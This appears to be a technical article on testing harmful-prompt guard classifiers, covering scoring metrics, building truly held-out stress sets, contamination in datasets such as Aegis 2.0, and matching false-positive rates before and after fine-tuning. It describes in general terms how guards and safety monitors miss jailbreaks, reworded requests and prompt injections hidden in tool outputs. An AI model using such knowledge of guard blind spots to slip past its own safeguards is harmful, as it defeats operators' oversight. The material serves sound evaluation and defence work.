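# Testing harmful-prompt classifiers on held-out stress sets and estimating their performance on mixed traffic

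## What a harmful-prompt classifier does and how it is scored

A guard model is a classifier that labels a user's prompt harmful or benign before a language model answers it. Companies use guard models to filter prompts to chatbots, coding assistants and similar products. If the guard labels a prompt benign, the surrounding software passes it to the main model. If the guard labels it harmful, the software usually returns a refusal, although Astroware AI's technical report *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a family of open guard models, also lists logging the prompt, routing it elsewhere or escalating it.

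The main model is normally trained to refuse harmful requests itself, and the guard is a separate layer that an operator can replace or retune without changing the model. Some guards check answers as well as prompts. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) presents an open guard of the same name, built mainly at the Allen Institute for AI. This guard labels whether the request is harmful, whether the response is harmful and whether the response is a refusal. Only the request label can stop the main model from running at all.

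### The main forms of guard

One way to build a guard is to start with an encoder, a language model that processes the whole prompt at once and turns it into vectors (lists of numbers). Each word's vector depends on the words both before and after it. Developers then add a classification head, a small layer of new weights that converts those vectors into one number per label. A current example is GLiGuard, a model with 0.3 billion parameters (adjustable weights) developed at Fastino Labs (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026, *GLiGuard*). Its head differs slightly from the standard design. The label names go into the input alongside the prompt, and the head scores the vector for each label. The same pass can then also return a harm category and a type of jailbreak (a prompt worded to get around a model's safety training).

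Most of the well-known open guards are decoders instead. A decoder, the kind of model behind a chatbot, generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A decoder guard receives the prompt inside a fixed template and writes its verdict as text, for instance the word "unsafe". Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and HaloGuard are all decoder guards, as are 11 of the 14 open guards compared in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026). Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial", and GuardReasoner generates a chain of reasoning before the verdict. A decoder can also be fitted with a head, and *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) compared this design with a generated verdict.

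An operator can also give a general-purpose model a policy to apply instead of training a classifier. Rao and colleagues did this with GPT-4, asking it whether reasonable assistant policies would allow an answer to the request. Alderete and colleagues used Ministral 3 8B Instruct, a smaller open model. With this approach, the operator can change the policy just by editing the instructions. But the 8-billion-parameter Ministral is about twenty times larger than the guards that Alderete and colleagues trained, and it would have to run on every request.

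A probe is a small classifier (sometimes just a weighted sum) that takes the main model's activations as input. These are the internal numbers the model's layers produce as it processes a prompt, and the probe learns to use them to separate harmful from benign prompts. It adds very little computation because the main model produces the activations anyway. However, a probe works only with the model whose activations it was trained on, and it needs access to that model's internals. None of the 14 downloadable guards in the comparison by Harsh and colleagues is a probe.

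### Scores, thresholds and what to count

A guard usually bases its verdict on a score. With a classification head, the score is the probability of the harmful label. With a decoder, it can be the probability of "unsafe" relative to "safe" as the next word. The guard flags a prompt when the score is above a threshold. Zaratiana and colleagues keep the threshold at 0.5 for GLiGuard's harm categories on every benchmark. Astroware AI sets a separate threshold for each of HaloGuard's labels, favouring catching harm in high-risk categories and letting users through in broadly legitimate ones.

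Lowering the threshold makes a classifier flag more harmful prompts and more benign ones. When Harsh and colleagues counted Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label as unsafe instead of safe, the same model flagged 84% of unsafe items, up from 47%. A higher catch rate is therefore weak evidence of a better guard unless the comparison also controls for how many benign prompts each guard flags. Testers usually do this by matching false-positive rates, setting each guard's threshold so that all of them flag the same share of one benign pool.

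To define the standard measures, suppose a tester runs 1,000 labelled prompts, 100 of them harmful, through a classifier.

| | Guard flags | Guard passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Benign prompts | 27 | 873 | 900 |
| All prompts | 117 | 883 | 1,000 |

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence (π): share of all prompts that are harmful | 100 / 1,000 | 10% |
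| Recall (R): share of harmful prompts that the guard flags | 90 / 100 | 90% |
| False-positive rate (F): share of benign prompts that the guard flags | 27 / 900 | 3% |
| Precision (P): share of flagged prompts that are harmful | 90 / 117 | 77% |
| Accuracy: share of all prompts with the right verdict | 963 / 1,000 | 96.3% |
| Balanced accuracy: mean of recall and the share of benign prompts passed | (90% + 97%) / 2 | 93.5% |
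| F1: harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR / (P + R) | 180 / 217 | 83% |

Some authors report the false-negative rate, which is 1 − R, or 10% here. Plain accuracy is the least useful figure in the table. A guard that never flagged anything would have 90% accuracy on these prompts, because 90% of them are benign, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as guessing. Recall and the false-positive rate are each calculated within one class. Precision needs care because it depends on both classes, so it changes with prevalence even if the guard's behavior stays the same.

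AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores rank prompts, without using a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores above a randomly chosen benign one. A value of 1 means perfect ordering and 0.5 means chance. The example has 100 × 900 = 90,000 harmful–benign pairs. In 78,570 of them (90 × 873), the guard flagged the harmful prompt and passed the benign one, so it scored the harmful prompt higher. In 270 (10 × 27), it did the reverse. In the remaining pairs, both prompts fall on the same side of the threshold, so their order can't be determined from the verdicts. The table therefore shows only that AUROC is between 0.873 and 0.997, and calculating the exact value requires the scores.

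### Fine-tuning

Most trained guards are built by fine-tuning someone else's model, which means training it further for the new task. The training program runs a labelled prompt through the model, measures how far the output is from the correct label, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over thousands of examples. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains small matrices beside them. If a layer has a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, LoRA replaces it with W + sBA, where B is d × r, A is r × k, s is a fixed scaling factor and the rank r is small. B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did before. For a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix and a rank of 16, LoRA trains 32,768 numbers instead of 1,048,576. In the 400-million-parameter models that Alderete and colleagues trained,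 LoRA added about 8 million weights, roughly a fiftieth of the number that full fine-tuning updated.

A harmful-prompt classifier can be trained from a general model or from an existing guard model. Rao and colleagues trained WildGuard from Mistral-7B, a general model, on about 87,000 examples. Aegis-Guard was fine-tuned from Llama Guard with LoRA on about 10,800 prompts.

Operators have several reasons to do this. The most basic is that a guard comes with its developers' definition of harm, which may not match the operator's policy. Rao and colleagues warn that guards built around other definitions may score lower on their test set for that reason alone. A new domain can also bring harmless requests that use harmful-sounding words, as when a security firm's customers ask about malware for defensive purposes. Language can affect scores too. While developing HaloGuard, Astroware AI found that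 non-Latin script alone raised the harm score, to near certainty on harmless sentences such as the Chinese for "the weather is nice today", and traced the fault to unbalanced training data. Attackers also change their methods. Rao and colleagues built WildGuard partly because existing open guards did decently on direct harmful requests but poorly on jailbreaks.

### Test sets and real traffic

The 1,000 prompts in the example form a two-class test set, which contains both harmful and benign prompts. Without the 900 benign prompts, it would be a one-class benchmark, in which every prompt has the same label. Recall would still be 90%, but the false-positive rate would be undefined (zero divided by zero), as would AUROC, which compares pairs of harmful and benign prompts. Precision would be 100% for any guard that flagged at least one prompt.

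Papers still often report F1 on harmful-only sets, where it is best converted to recall. Precision is always 100% on these sets, so F1 equals 2R / (1 + R), where R is recall. This makes a weak guard look better than it is. Rao and colleagues report an F1 of 67.2% for Llama Guard on HarmBench's harmful prompts, which corresponds to a recall of only about 51%.

A mixed population is the stream of harmful and benign requests that a deployed guard receives. Unlike in a test set, nobody has chosen the proportions of the two classes or labelled the prompts. Test sets are often split almost evenly, while most real requests are benign. ToxicChat is the standard set closest to real traffic, because its prompts come from users of a public chatbot demonstration, but its share of harmful prompts still depends on which prompts are selected. Harmful prompts make up 7.3% of the 10,165 prompts that Alderete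 and colleagues used and 12.7% of the 2,853 human-labelled test prompts that Rao and colleagues used.

Two of the sets below were built to test the main model and only later used to test guards. *HarmBench* (2024) supplies harmful requests for measuring how often an attack gets a model to comply. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) built the set in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* to score how useful a jailbroken answer is to the person asking. A guard test uses only the prompts from these sets, not the model's answers.

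| Set | What it contains | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them text only, including cybercrime, weapons and copyright violations | One: harmful |
| StrongREJECT | 313 forbidden prompts in six categories, all of which leading models refused | One: harmful |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 handwritten prompts on subjects such as child abuse, self-harm and fraud | One: harmful |
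| WildGuardTest | About 1,700 synthetic prompts, direct and adversarial, with human labels | Two |
| WildJailbreak | Synthetic prompts in four groups: direct or adversarial, harmful or benign | Two |
| ToxicChat | Real user prompts from the Vicuna chatbot demonstration | Two, mostly benign |
| Aegis 2.0 | 33,416 human-labelled rows of prompts from conversations with language models | Two |
| XSTest | 250 safe prompts that look unsafe, with harmful ones for contrast | Two |
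| OR-Bench | A large set of benign prompts that look harmful, and a separate set of 655 toxic prompts | One in each set |

HarmBench, StrongREJECT and SimpleSafetyTests contain only harmful prompts, so they are one-class benchmarks. OR-Bench consists of two one-class sets, one harmful and one benign, and Alderete and colleagues report results on each separately. XSTest has both classes, but its safe prompts are what distinguish it. Like the benign prompts in OR-Bench, they are hard benign prompts, meaning harmless requests that resemble harmful ones in topic, vocabulary or phrasing. Many authors call the false-positive rate on such prompts over-refusal. It is normally much higher than the false-positive rate on ordinary requests, so neither rate should be used as an estimate of the other.

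Rao and colleagues report two different sizes for WildGuardTest. Their breakdown by category adds up to 945 benign and 754 harmful prompts (1,699 in total), but their summary of benchmarks lists 946 and 810 (1,756 in total). The lower total is more plausible, because the higher one exceeds the 1,725 items they sent for annotation.

The harmful-only sets also lean towards clear cases. *HarmBench* removed or altered requests that many people might make for innocent reasons, and Souly and colleagues kept only prompts that the major providers' models already refused. These choices make the labels more trustworthy, but they leave out many of the ambiguous requests on which a guard's verdict is most open to dispute.

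Testers often use sets like these as stress sets, meaning harmful prompts chosen to be hard or unlike the guard's training data. An operator who has just fine-tuned a guard for a new policy or language first needs to know whether the fine-tuning lowered its recall, especially on harmful prompts that look nothing like the new examples. Even if recall has not dropped, a score on harmful prompts alone may not predict how the guard will perform in use, where most prompts are benign.

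## Building a stress set that is really held out

Testers use a stress set to measure how a guard handles harmful prompts it did not learn from, so developers must keep those prompts out of training, tuning and threshold setting. Even if they exclude the exact prompts, the training file may contain a paraphrase of a test prompt, hundreds of prompts from the same collection, or thousands written by the same language model. Any of these can make the test easier than it would be with truly unfamiliar prompts. A recall figure on "held-out" prompts therefore means little unless the tester says which of these related prompts the developers also excluded.

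### Levels of holding out

The levels below run roughly from weakest to strongest.

| What developers hold out | What the test measures | What training and test data may still share |
|---|---|---|
| Random rows | Performance on more data of exactly the same kind | Everything, including identical prompts |
| Deduplicated prompts | The same, without credit for remembered prompts | Paraphrases, sources, topics, style |
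| Whole datasets | Performance on prompts that other people collected and labelled | Topics, common jailbreak techniques, prompts copied between datasets |
| Harm categories | Whether the guard recognises a kind of harm it has no examples of | Formatting, phrasing, the model that wrote the prompts |
| Wording styles | Whether the verdict depends on how someone phrases a request | Topics and the underlying requests |
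| Text generators | Whether the guard has learned the habits of the model that wrote the prompts | Topics and the instructions given to the generator |

The order isn't strict. If developers leave one harm category of a dataset out of training but keep the rest, the test prompts still have the same formatting as the training prompts, so the test may be easier than one on a new dataset. Testers can also combine levels, for instance by taking a new harm category from a new dataset.

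The default in machine learning is a random split, in which the tester shuffles all the rows and sets some aside. The rows set aside give a fair estimate of performance on future prompts only if those prompts come from the same mixture of sources. A random split also leaves duplicates in both the training and test sets.

Near-duplicates are harder to remove than exact duplicates. One way to find them is to look for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or word pieces. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), which trains a guard for AI agents, reports that its training data shares many short runs with its test sets, as any two English texts would, but no runs of ten. Matching n-grams finds copied text but misses rewording. *StepGuard* (2026), which also trains an agent guard, instead compares embeddings, vectors that lie close together when two texts have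 similar meanings. For at least 99.7% of test instructions, the most similar training instruction had a cosine similarity below 0.90 (identical directions score 1). Any such cut-off is arbitrary. A more convincing check in *StepGuard* was to retrain the guard without the training examples whose tools resembled those in the benchmarks, which did not systematically lower its scores.

Even a good near-duplicate search can miss data derived from a benchmark. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that paraphrases, discussions and synthetic examples based on test questions can stay in the training data after the questions are removed.

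The evidence on how much wording affects guards is mixed. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) tested Qwen3Guard on harmful requests, of which it flagged only 26%. Shifting the guard's internal activations in a direction associated with blunter phrasing raised this to 91%, while a random shift of the same size had almost no effect. A direction learned only from harmless prompts still raised it to 70%. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) compared verdicts before and after rewording prompts with typos, four styles written by language models and a human paraphrase. In general-purpose guards, these rewordings changed at most 1.4 percentage points more verdicts than a placebo did, and translation into other languages had larger effects. Both results could be right if guards react to how explicit a prompt's purpose is and hardly at all to tone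 or grammar. If so, a stress set for wording should include indirect versions of blunt requests, and translated prompts should be tested separately.

Holding out a text generator matters because many safety datasets are synthetic. *HaloGuard 1.0* warns that generated prompts tend to be grammatically uniform and overly explicit, so a classifier can learn these artefacts instead of the policy. The problem is worst when a model wrote the harmful prompts and people wrote the benign ones, because signs of machine writing then reveal the label. HaloGuard's developers had their generator write each harmful prompt paired with a harmless one in the same tone and vocabulary. Even then, recall can fall on text from a generator that the training data did not include.

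### Leave-one-dataset-out testing

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) has the most detailed measurement of what changes when testers hold out whole datasets. Fomin compiled 18 datasets with about 105,000 samples, 47% of them malicious, and ran each sample through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model. Fomin then trained linear probes on the 4,096 final-layer activations at the last token of the user's message. The probes were logistic regressions, which convert a weighted sum of the activations to a probability.

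Fomin then tested the same kind of probe in two main ways. The first was five-fold cross-validation, which shuffles all the samples together, splits them into five parts, and tests each part with a probe trained on the other four. The second was leave-one-dataset-out testing, which tests each dataset with a probe trained on all the others. Fomin merged two closely related datasets first, so this took 17 rounds.

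AUROC fell from 0.996 in cross-validation to 0.912 when the test dataset was held out of training, so the share of malicious–benign pairs that the probe ranked the wrong way rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. The drop did not appear on the official test splits that six of the datasets provide. AUROC there was 0.997 because the test samples came from the same sources as the training samples. With three other language models, the gap between cross-validation and held-out AUROC was 8.0 to 16.5 points.

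Some of the drop may come from pooling. Each round produces a different probe, and a score of 0.3 from one probe may not mean the same as 0.3 from another, which lowers an AUROC calculated over all the probes' scores. Fomin found that the best threshold varied from 0.01 to 0.73 between datasets. But accuracy on individual datasets, which involves no pooling, also fell.

| Dataset | Share malicious | Accuracy, same-source test split | Accuracy, dataset held out | Gap (points) |
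|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracy columns use different samples from each dataset, so small differences between them mean little. The large differences matter, and they appear on both harmless and harmful prompts. The false-positive rate on Enron, which consists of ordinary business emails, rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. Recall on Mosscap, which consists of attempts to extract a password, fell by a fifth.

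Fomin's explanation is that a probe can learn which dataset a sample came from. Six of the datasets are entirely malicious and five entirely benign, so a classifier can label their samples correctly by recognizing the source, without detecting anything harmful. For example, every Enron email in the collection is benign, so a classifier can label a sample benign just because it is formatted like one. Going by the dataset sizes in the paper, a classifier that always identified the source and gave each sample that source's more common label would be right about 90% of the time in cross-validation. Leave-one-dataset-out testing prevents this because the classifier hasn't learned a label for the held-out dataset.

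A sample's source dataset is easy to identify. A second classifier, trained to do this, was 96.6% accurate, compared with 5.6% for guessing. It used features from a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses activations as a much larger set of mostly inactive features. Accuracy was 89.1% with the raw activations used by the probe that had the 0.912 AUROC.

To check whether single-label datasets caused the whole effect, Fomin repeated the comparison using only mixed-label datasets. The gap was 41.1 points, or 12.5 after removing BIPIA, a prompt-injection set that is 95% malicious. These figures are hard to reconcile with the main results, where accuracy on the same six datasets averaged about 74% when each was held out, so the gap could not exceed 26 points even with perfect cross-validation accuracy. The check must come from a separate run or use another measure, but the paper doesn't describe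 it. Still, two of the four mixed-label datasets in the table above have gaps of 18 and 25 points, which supports the conclusion that mixed labels do not remove the problem.

It is less certain whether source recognition causes the gap. Deleting the autoencoder features that Fomin identified as dataset shortcuts changed AUROC by only 0.1 points, and Fomin doesn't claim that these features explain the drop. Seven standard remedies, such as reweighting the datasets, improved held-out accuracy by at most 0.7 points. The gap may exist simply because new datasets contain different attacks.

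The results also apply only loosely to harmful-prompt guards. Much of the collection is prompt injection, where instructions are hidden in emails, documents or tool outputs to hijack an AI agent. Only 920 of the roughly 49,000 malicious samples come from its two sets of direct harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench. Fomin tested probes, and a fully fine-tuned guard could behave differently. Fomin works for Zenity, a security vendor with a commercial interest in showing that existing guards fall short, although the main result also counts against Fomin's own classifier.

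On those direct requests, recall with the dataset held out was 90.8% for AdvBench and 42.8% for HarmBench, so an average would not describe either one. When Fomin held out both datasets, and therefore the whole category, accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. The two datasets are very similar, so holding out only one had left similar examples in training. Holding out other categories lowered accuracy by less than four points. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) also reports that its guard remained robust on harm categories missing from training. How hard a held-out category is seems to depend on what the remaining training data covers.

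### Newly written prompts for released guards

Outsiders usually can't run a leave-one-dataset-out test on a released guard, because they would have to retrain it and may not know exactly what its developers trained it on. They can write new prompts instead. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten released guards on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 written for the study. Most of the new prompts put a request in a professional setting, such as a security test or academic research.

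Young reports accuracy, and every guard did worse on the new prompts. However, 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are benign, compared with only 10 of the 145 new ones. A guard that passed everything would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, a gap of 31 points, even though its recall is zero on both.

Young's other figures let us estimate recall separately for the new and public prompts. For example, Qwen3Guard-8B caught 82.0% of all 935 harmful prompts, or 767. It classified 49 of the new prompts correctly, and between zero and ten of those were benign. It therefore caught 39 to 49 of the 135 new harmful prompts and 718 to 728 of the 800 public ones. The last two columns below show the same estimates for the nine guards for which Young lists a gap.

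| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Gap (points) | Estimated recall, public | Estimated recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 | 58–59% | 47–55% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 27.8 | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 | 82–83% | 43–50% |
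| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 38.6 | 48–49% | 22–30% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 40.6 | 48–49% | 19–26% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 90–91% | 29–36% |

WildGuard's published figures are slightly inconsistent, so its estimates are rougher. LlamaGuard-3-8B has an accuracy gap of 26 points but almost no recall gap, because it missed most harmful prompts in both sets. Qwen3Guard's recall did fall, by more than 50 points. Young recommends that operators who expect new attacks consider the two guards with the smallest gaps, but these correctly passed only about 65% of benign prompts. Their steadier recall is weak evidence that they generalise better, because the guards weren't compared at matched false-positive rates.

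Young suggests that the gaps may be due to contamination, meaning that developers had trained the guards on the public test prompts, but accepts that the study can't prove this. The gaps could also arise because the new prompts are harder. The public prompts mostly state a harmful aim outright, while Young wrote the new ones to hide it and acknowledges a possible bias towards attacks expected to succeed.

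Some of the new labels are also debatable. The prompts labeled as ones a guard should refuse include a question about which household chemicals people should never mix and a plea for a late refund after a grandmother's death. A guard that allows these has arguably made no mistake. Young's annotators agreed closely with each other (a kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement), but their labels may still not match the guards' own policies.

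The order of the guards also changed, which greater difficulty alone would not necessarily cause. Qwen3Guard had the highest recall on public prompts but fell below WildGuard and Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B on new ones. The cause could be contamination or Qwen3Guard's middle label, "controversial", since the model's measured recall depends heavily on whether testers count that label as unsafe. In describing how the study read the guards' answers, Young mentions "safe" and "unsafe" but not "controversial", and requests in a professional setting are the kind a guard might give that label.

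A drop this large can occur without contamination. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained guards on about 85,000 conversations from which they had excluded seven kinds of failure, including jailbreaks. They then had a language model search samples of the training data for each excluded kind. It usually flagged under 1% of conversations, and most of those flags were mistakes. With the threshold set to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations, a guard built on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 caught 90.8% of unsafe conversations like those in training, 46.3% of jailbreaks and an average of about 31% across the seven excluded kinds (the paper's average, 38.8%, also includes the familiar unsafe conversations). The jailbreak result, a drop of 44.5 points, is the closest to a prompt guard's task, because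 these guards score whole conversations and several of the seven failures lie in the model's answer.

*GuardNet* (2026) also has difficulty separating the two explanations. It reports that protectai-v2, a released detector, scored a perfect F1 on a benchmark that overlaps with public data, and attributes this to memorisation. On 200 JailbreakBench prompts that were new to every detector in the comparison, protectai-v2 did worse than GuardNet's own model, whose AUROC was 0.747. But protectai-v2 is a prompt-injection detector, and JailbreakBench contains plain harmful requests. In Fomin's tests, a ProtectAI v2 detector caught no requests of this kind, so protectai-v2 would probably do poorly on JailbreakBench even if it had memorised nothing.

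A tester could separate contamination from difficulty by writing new prompts that match the public ones in topic, length and bluntness. If recall fell on these too, contamination would be the more likely explanation. If recall stayed high, the harder wording of the other new prompts would explain their lower scores. Young's comparison doesn't include such a set, but it shows that a high score on public benchmarks is a poor predictor of performance on prompts that hide their purpose.

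### Overlap and conflicting labels in Aegis 2.0

A single dataset's official training and test splits can overlap, even when people have labelled every row. Alderete and colleagues audited Aegis 2.0 before training classifiers on it and found that 219 of the 1,964 test rows (11.2%) had a prompt that also appeared in the training data. For 34 of these, the training and test labels disagreed. They removed the overlapping rows, along with 36 whose text the publishers had redacted, and tested on the remaining 1,709. They reported the overlap to the dataset's maintainers on 27 September 2026, and their October paper lists the issue as open.

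The training data also had problems, including 165 prompts that carried both labels. A second training file of 5,000 rows repeated 3,363 unsafe prompts from the main file, which raised the unsafe share of the training data from 50.7% to 59.1%. Deduplicating only the main file would not remove these repeats.

How much the overlap distorts a score depends on how often the training labels match the test labels. Suppose a guard is right on 85% of the 1,709 clean rows and repeats the training label on the 219 overlapping ones. It would be right on 185 of those, or 84.5%, and its overall accuracy would hardly change. If all 219 training labels had matched the test labels, its overall accuracy would have risen to 86.7%, enough to mislead someone comparing it with a guard that had never trained on Aegis 2.0.

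The conflicting labels may be the bigger problem. The same prompt received different labels in 15.5% of the overlapping rows. If each label is wrong with probability e, independently of the other, the two disagree with probability 2e(1 − e), so e is about 8.5%. Even a perfect guard would then score only about 91.5%. This estimate is rough because repeated prompts may not be typical of the dataset.

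Test prompts can also overlap with another dataset's training prompts. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* measured this overlap with Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words two prompts share divided by the number of distinct words in either. It found that 10.2% of Aegis 2.0 test prompts had a similarity of 0.9 or higher to at least one WildGuard training prompt, compared with 0.0% of WildGuard test prompts against Aegis 2.0 training prompts. The Aegis 2.0 test set is therefore not fully held out for a guard trained on WildGuard's data, even though the two datasets have different publishers.

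### A checklist

1. **Deduplicate.** Compare the stress set with every file used for training, tuning or threshold setting, including any supplementary ones and, where its developers have published it, the training data of the guard you start from. Remove exact matches after standardising case and spacing. Then search for near matches by shared word runs and by embeddings, and read the closest pairs yourself.

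2. **Check the labels against the guard's own policy.** Relabel a sample under that policy, and set aside prompts on which the policy and the original label disagree. Definitions can matter enormously. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) judged whole exchanges, and at least 93% of the answers to malicious prompts in its data were safe. On those labels, existing guards trained for prompts or under other definitions reached a precision of at most 50%. A prompt guard can follow its own policy correctly and still do badly there.

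3. **Record provenance.** For each prompt, note the dataset, where that dataset got it, the harm category, the language, the style and the person or model that wrote it. You can then state the level of holding out and report recall separately for each source. If the set has several sources and both classes, train a small classifier to name the source, as Fomin recommends. If it succeeds easily, check whether source and label coincide.

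4. **Freeze the set before training.** Fix the prompts, the labels and the rule for reading the guard's answers, and save a hash of the file (a short code that changes if anything in the file does). Make the set large enough to detect the change in recall you care about. Don't use it to choose a learning rate, a stopping point or a threshold. If you find a wrong label later, correct it for every guard in the comparison and report the results both ways.

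## Comparing recall before and after fine-tuning

To find out whether fine-tuning has reduced a guard's recall, a tester runs the frozen stress set through the original guard and then through the fine-tuned one. The tester must use the same instructions around the prompts, the same length limit and the same rule for reading the answers both times. Otherwise recall can change for reasons unrelated to the new weights. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026), general models judged whether images were safe, and the AUROC of one of them, Qwen3-VL-8B, ranged from about 0.72 to 0.78 depending only on the wording of the question.

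The tester should save every prompt's score as well as the verdict, because several of the checks below involve moving the threshold afterwards.

### Matching the false-positive rate

The tester should choose a rule for setting the threshold, such as "flag 1% of this pool of benign prompts", write it down before seeing any results, and apply it to both versions. Using the same threshold for both, usually 0.5, can make the comparison unfair because fine-tuning can change the scale of the scores, so 0.5 may be a stricter cut-off in one version than in the other. The scores are not reliable probabilities to begin with. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) examined nine guard models on 12 benchmarks and found that they tended to be overconfident.

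To apply this rule, the tester scores the benign pool with the original guard, sorts the scores and places the threshold just below the top 1%. The tester then repeats this with the fine-tuned guard, which will usually get a different threshold, and compares the two versions' recall on the stress set, each at its own threshold. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* calibrated its monitors this way on 10,000 benign prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Its results held after recalibration on a second collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M.

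The reported false-positive rate should come from a second pool of benign prompts, because on the prompts used to set the threshold it is 1% by construction. *Gate AI* (2026), which compares its own detector with competitors', chose thresholds on the same rows it then scored and acknowledges that this slightly inflates its matched results.

Testers should also count the flags directly rather than estimate rates by interpolating between points on a curve. One public implementation of text-similarity guardrails for AI agents used interpolation and gave a false-positive rate of 50.0% for one classifier at a threshold of 0.5. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) counted the flags and found a rate of 1.5% (23 of 1,500).

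Matching also requires finely graded scores. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) asked QwQ-32B, a general reasoning model, to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. With reasoning switched off, recall at a 1% false-positive rate was zero on five of nine safety test sets, probably because so many items shared the same few values. Average recall was 10.0% using the stated confidence and 30.6% using the probability of the verdict word.

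### Threshold shifts and ranking losses

Recall at a fixed threshold can fall for two reasons. In a threshold shift, the scores of harmful and benign prompts fall together and their order stays the same, so a lower threshold restores the lost recall at the old false-positive rate. In a ranking loss, some harmful prompts score below benign prompts that they used to outscore. A lower threshold can catch them, but only by flagging more benign prompts than before.

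A change in the mix of training examples is enough to cause a threshold shift. Suppose a classifier's scores are accurate probabilities, and its developers double the number of safe examples in the training data. The odds of harm then halve for every prompt. A prompt that scored 0.60 (odds of 1.5) now scores 0.43 (odds of 0.75) and passes at a threshold of 0.5, although the order of the prompts hasn't changed. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes this effect in practice: doubling the proportion of safe examples made the model more permissive, and some borderline prompts moved from unsafe to safe. (The report later describes the models trained with extra safe examples as the stricter ones, which is probably a slip.)

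Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier from Meta, shows how large an effect the threshold can have. It detects prompt injection, so its numbers don't carry over to harmful-prompt guards, but the same reasoning applies. In *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned it for three epochs (passes through the training data) and tested it on 4,004 texts containing injections and 3,998 benign ones. They used one seed and kept the threshold at 0.5.

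| Version | Recall | False-positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 13.6% | 0.08% | 0.931 |
| After epoch 1 | 87.6% | 0.05% | 0.990 |
| After epoch 2 | 90.7% | 2.6% | 0.991 |
| After epoch 3 | 92.9% | 4.7% | 0.991 |

The original guard ranked the texts fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.931, but missed 86% of the injections because few of them scored above 0.5. The first epoch improved the ranking and raised the scores of injections. After that, AUROC barely moved, while recall rose by about five points and the false-positive rate rose from 0.05% to 4.7%. The guard caught about 213 more injections and flagged about 185 more benign texts, which looks much more like a threshold shift than better detection. A tester who looked only at recall would conclude that the third epoch was the best, and would report a five-point loss if later training reversed the shift.

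In the same study, the original guard caught 16.5% of 1,870 injections of one type at its default threshold and 52.7% at a threshold that allowed 1% false positives. The retrained guard caught 87.8% at the same false-positive rate. About half of the 71-point increase from 16.5% to 87.8% therefore came from moving the threshold and half from better ranking.

A guard can rank prompts worse after fine-tuning even if its AUROC barely changes. AUROC equals the average recall over all false-positive rates, so the range below 1% contributes at most 0.01 to it. A guard with an AUROC of 0.990 could lose all its recall in that range, where many operators would want to run it, and still have an AUROC of at least 0.980. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, WildGuard had an AUROC of 0.96 on indirectly worded harmful requests but flagged only 54% of them at the 1% threshold.

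Chegini and colleagues found that accuracy can be misleading in the same way. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B as a safety classifier and tested it on nine sets of prompts and responses, with and without a chain of reasoning before the verdict. Reasoning raised accuracy, and at the default threshold the reasoning version had a recall of 76.9% and a false-positive rate of 15.3%. At a threshold giving a 1% false-positive rate, its recall was only 13.8%, compared with 40.0% without reasoning. Reasoning pushed scores towards 0 or 1 even when the verdict was wrong, which left many safe items with scores as high as those of clearly unsafe ones.

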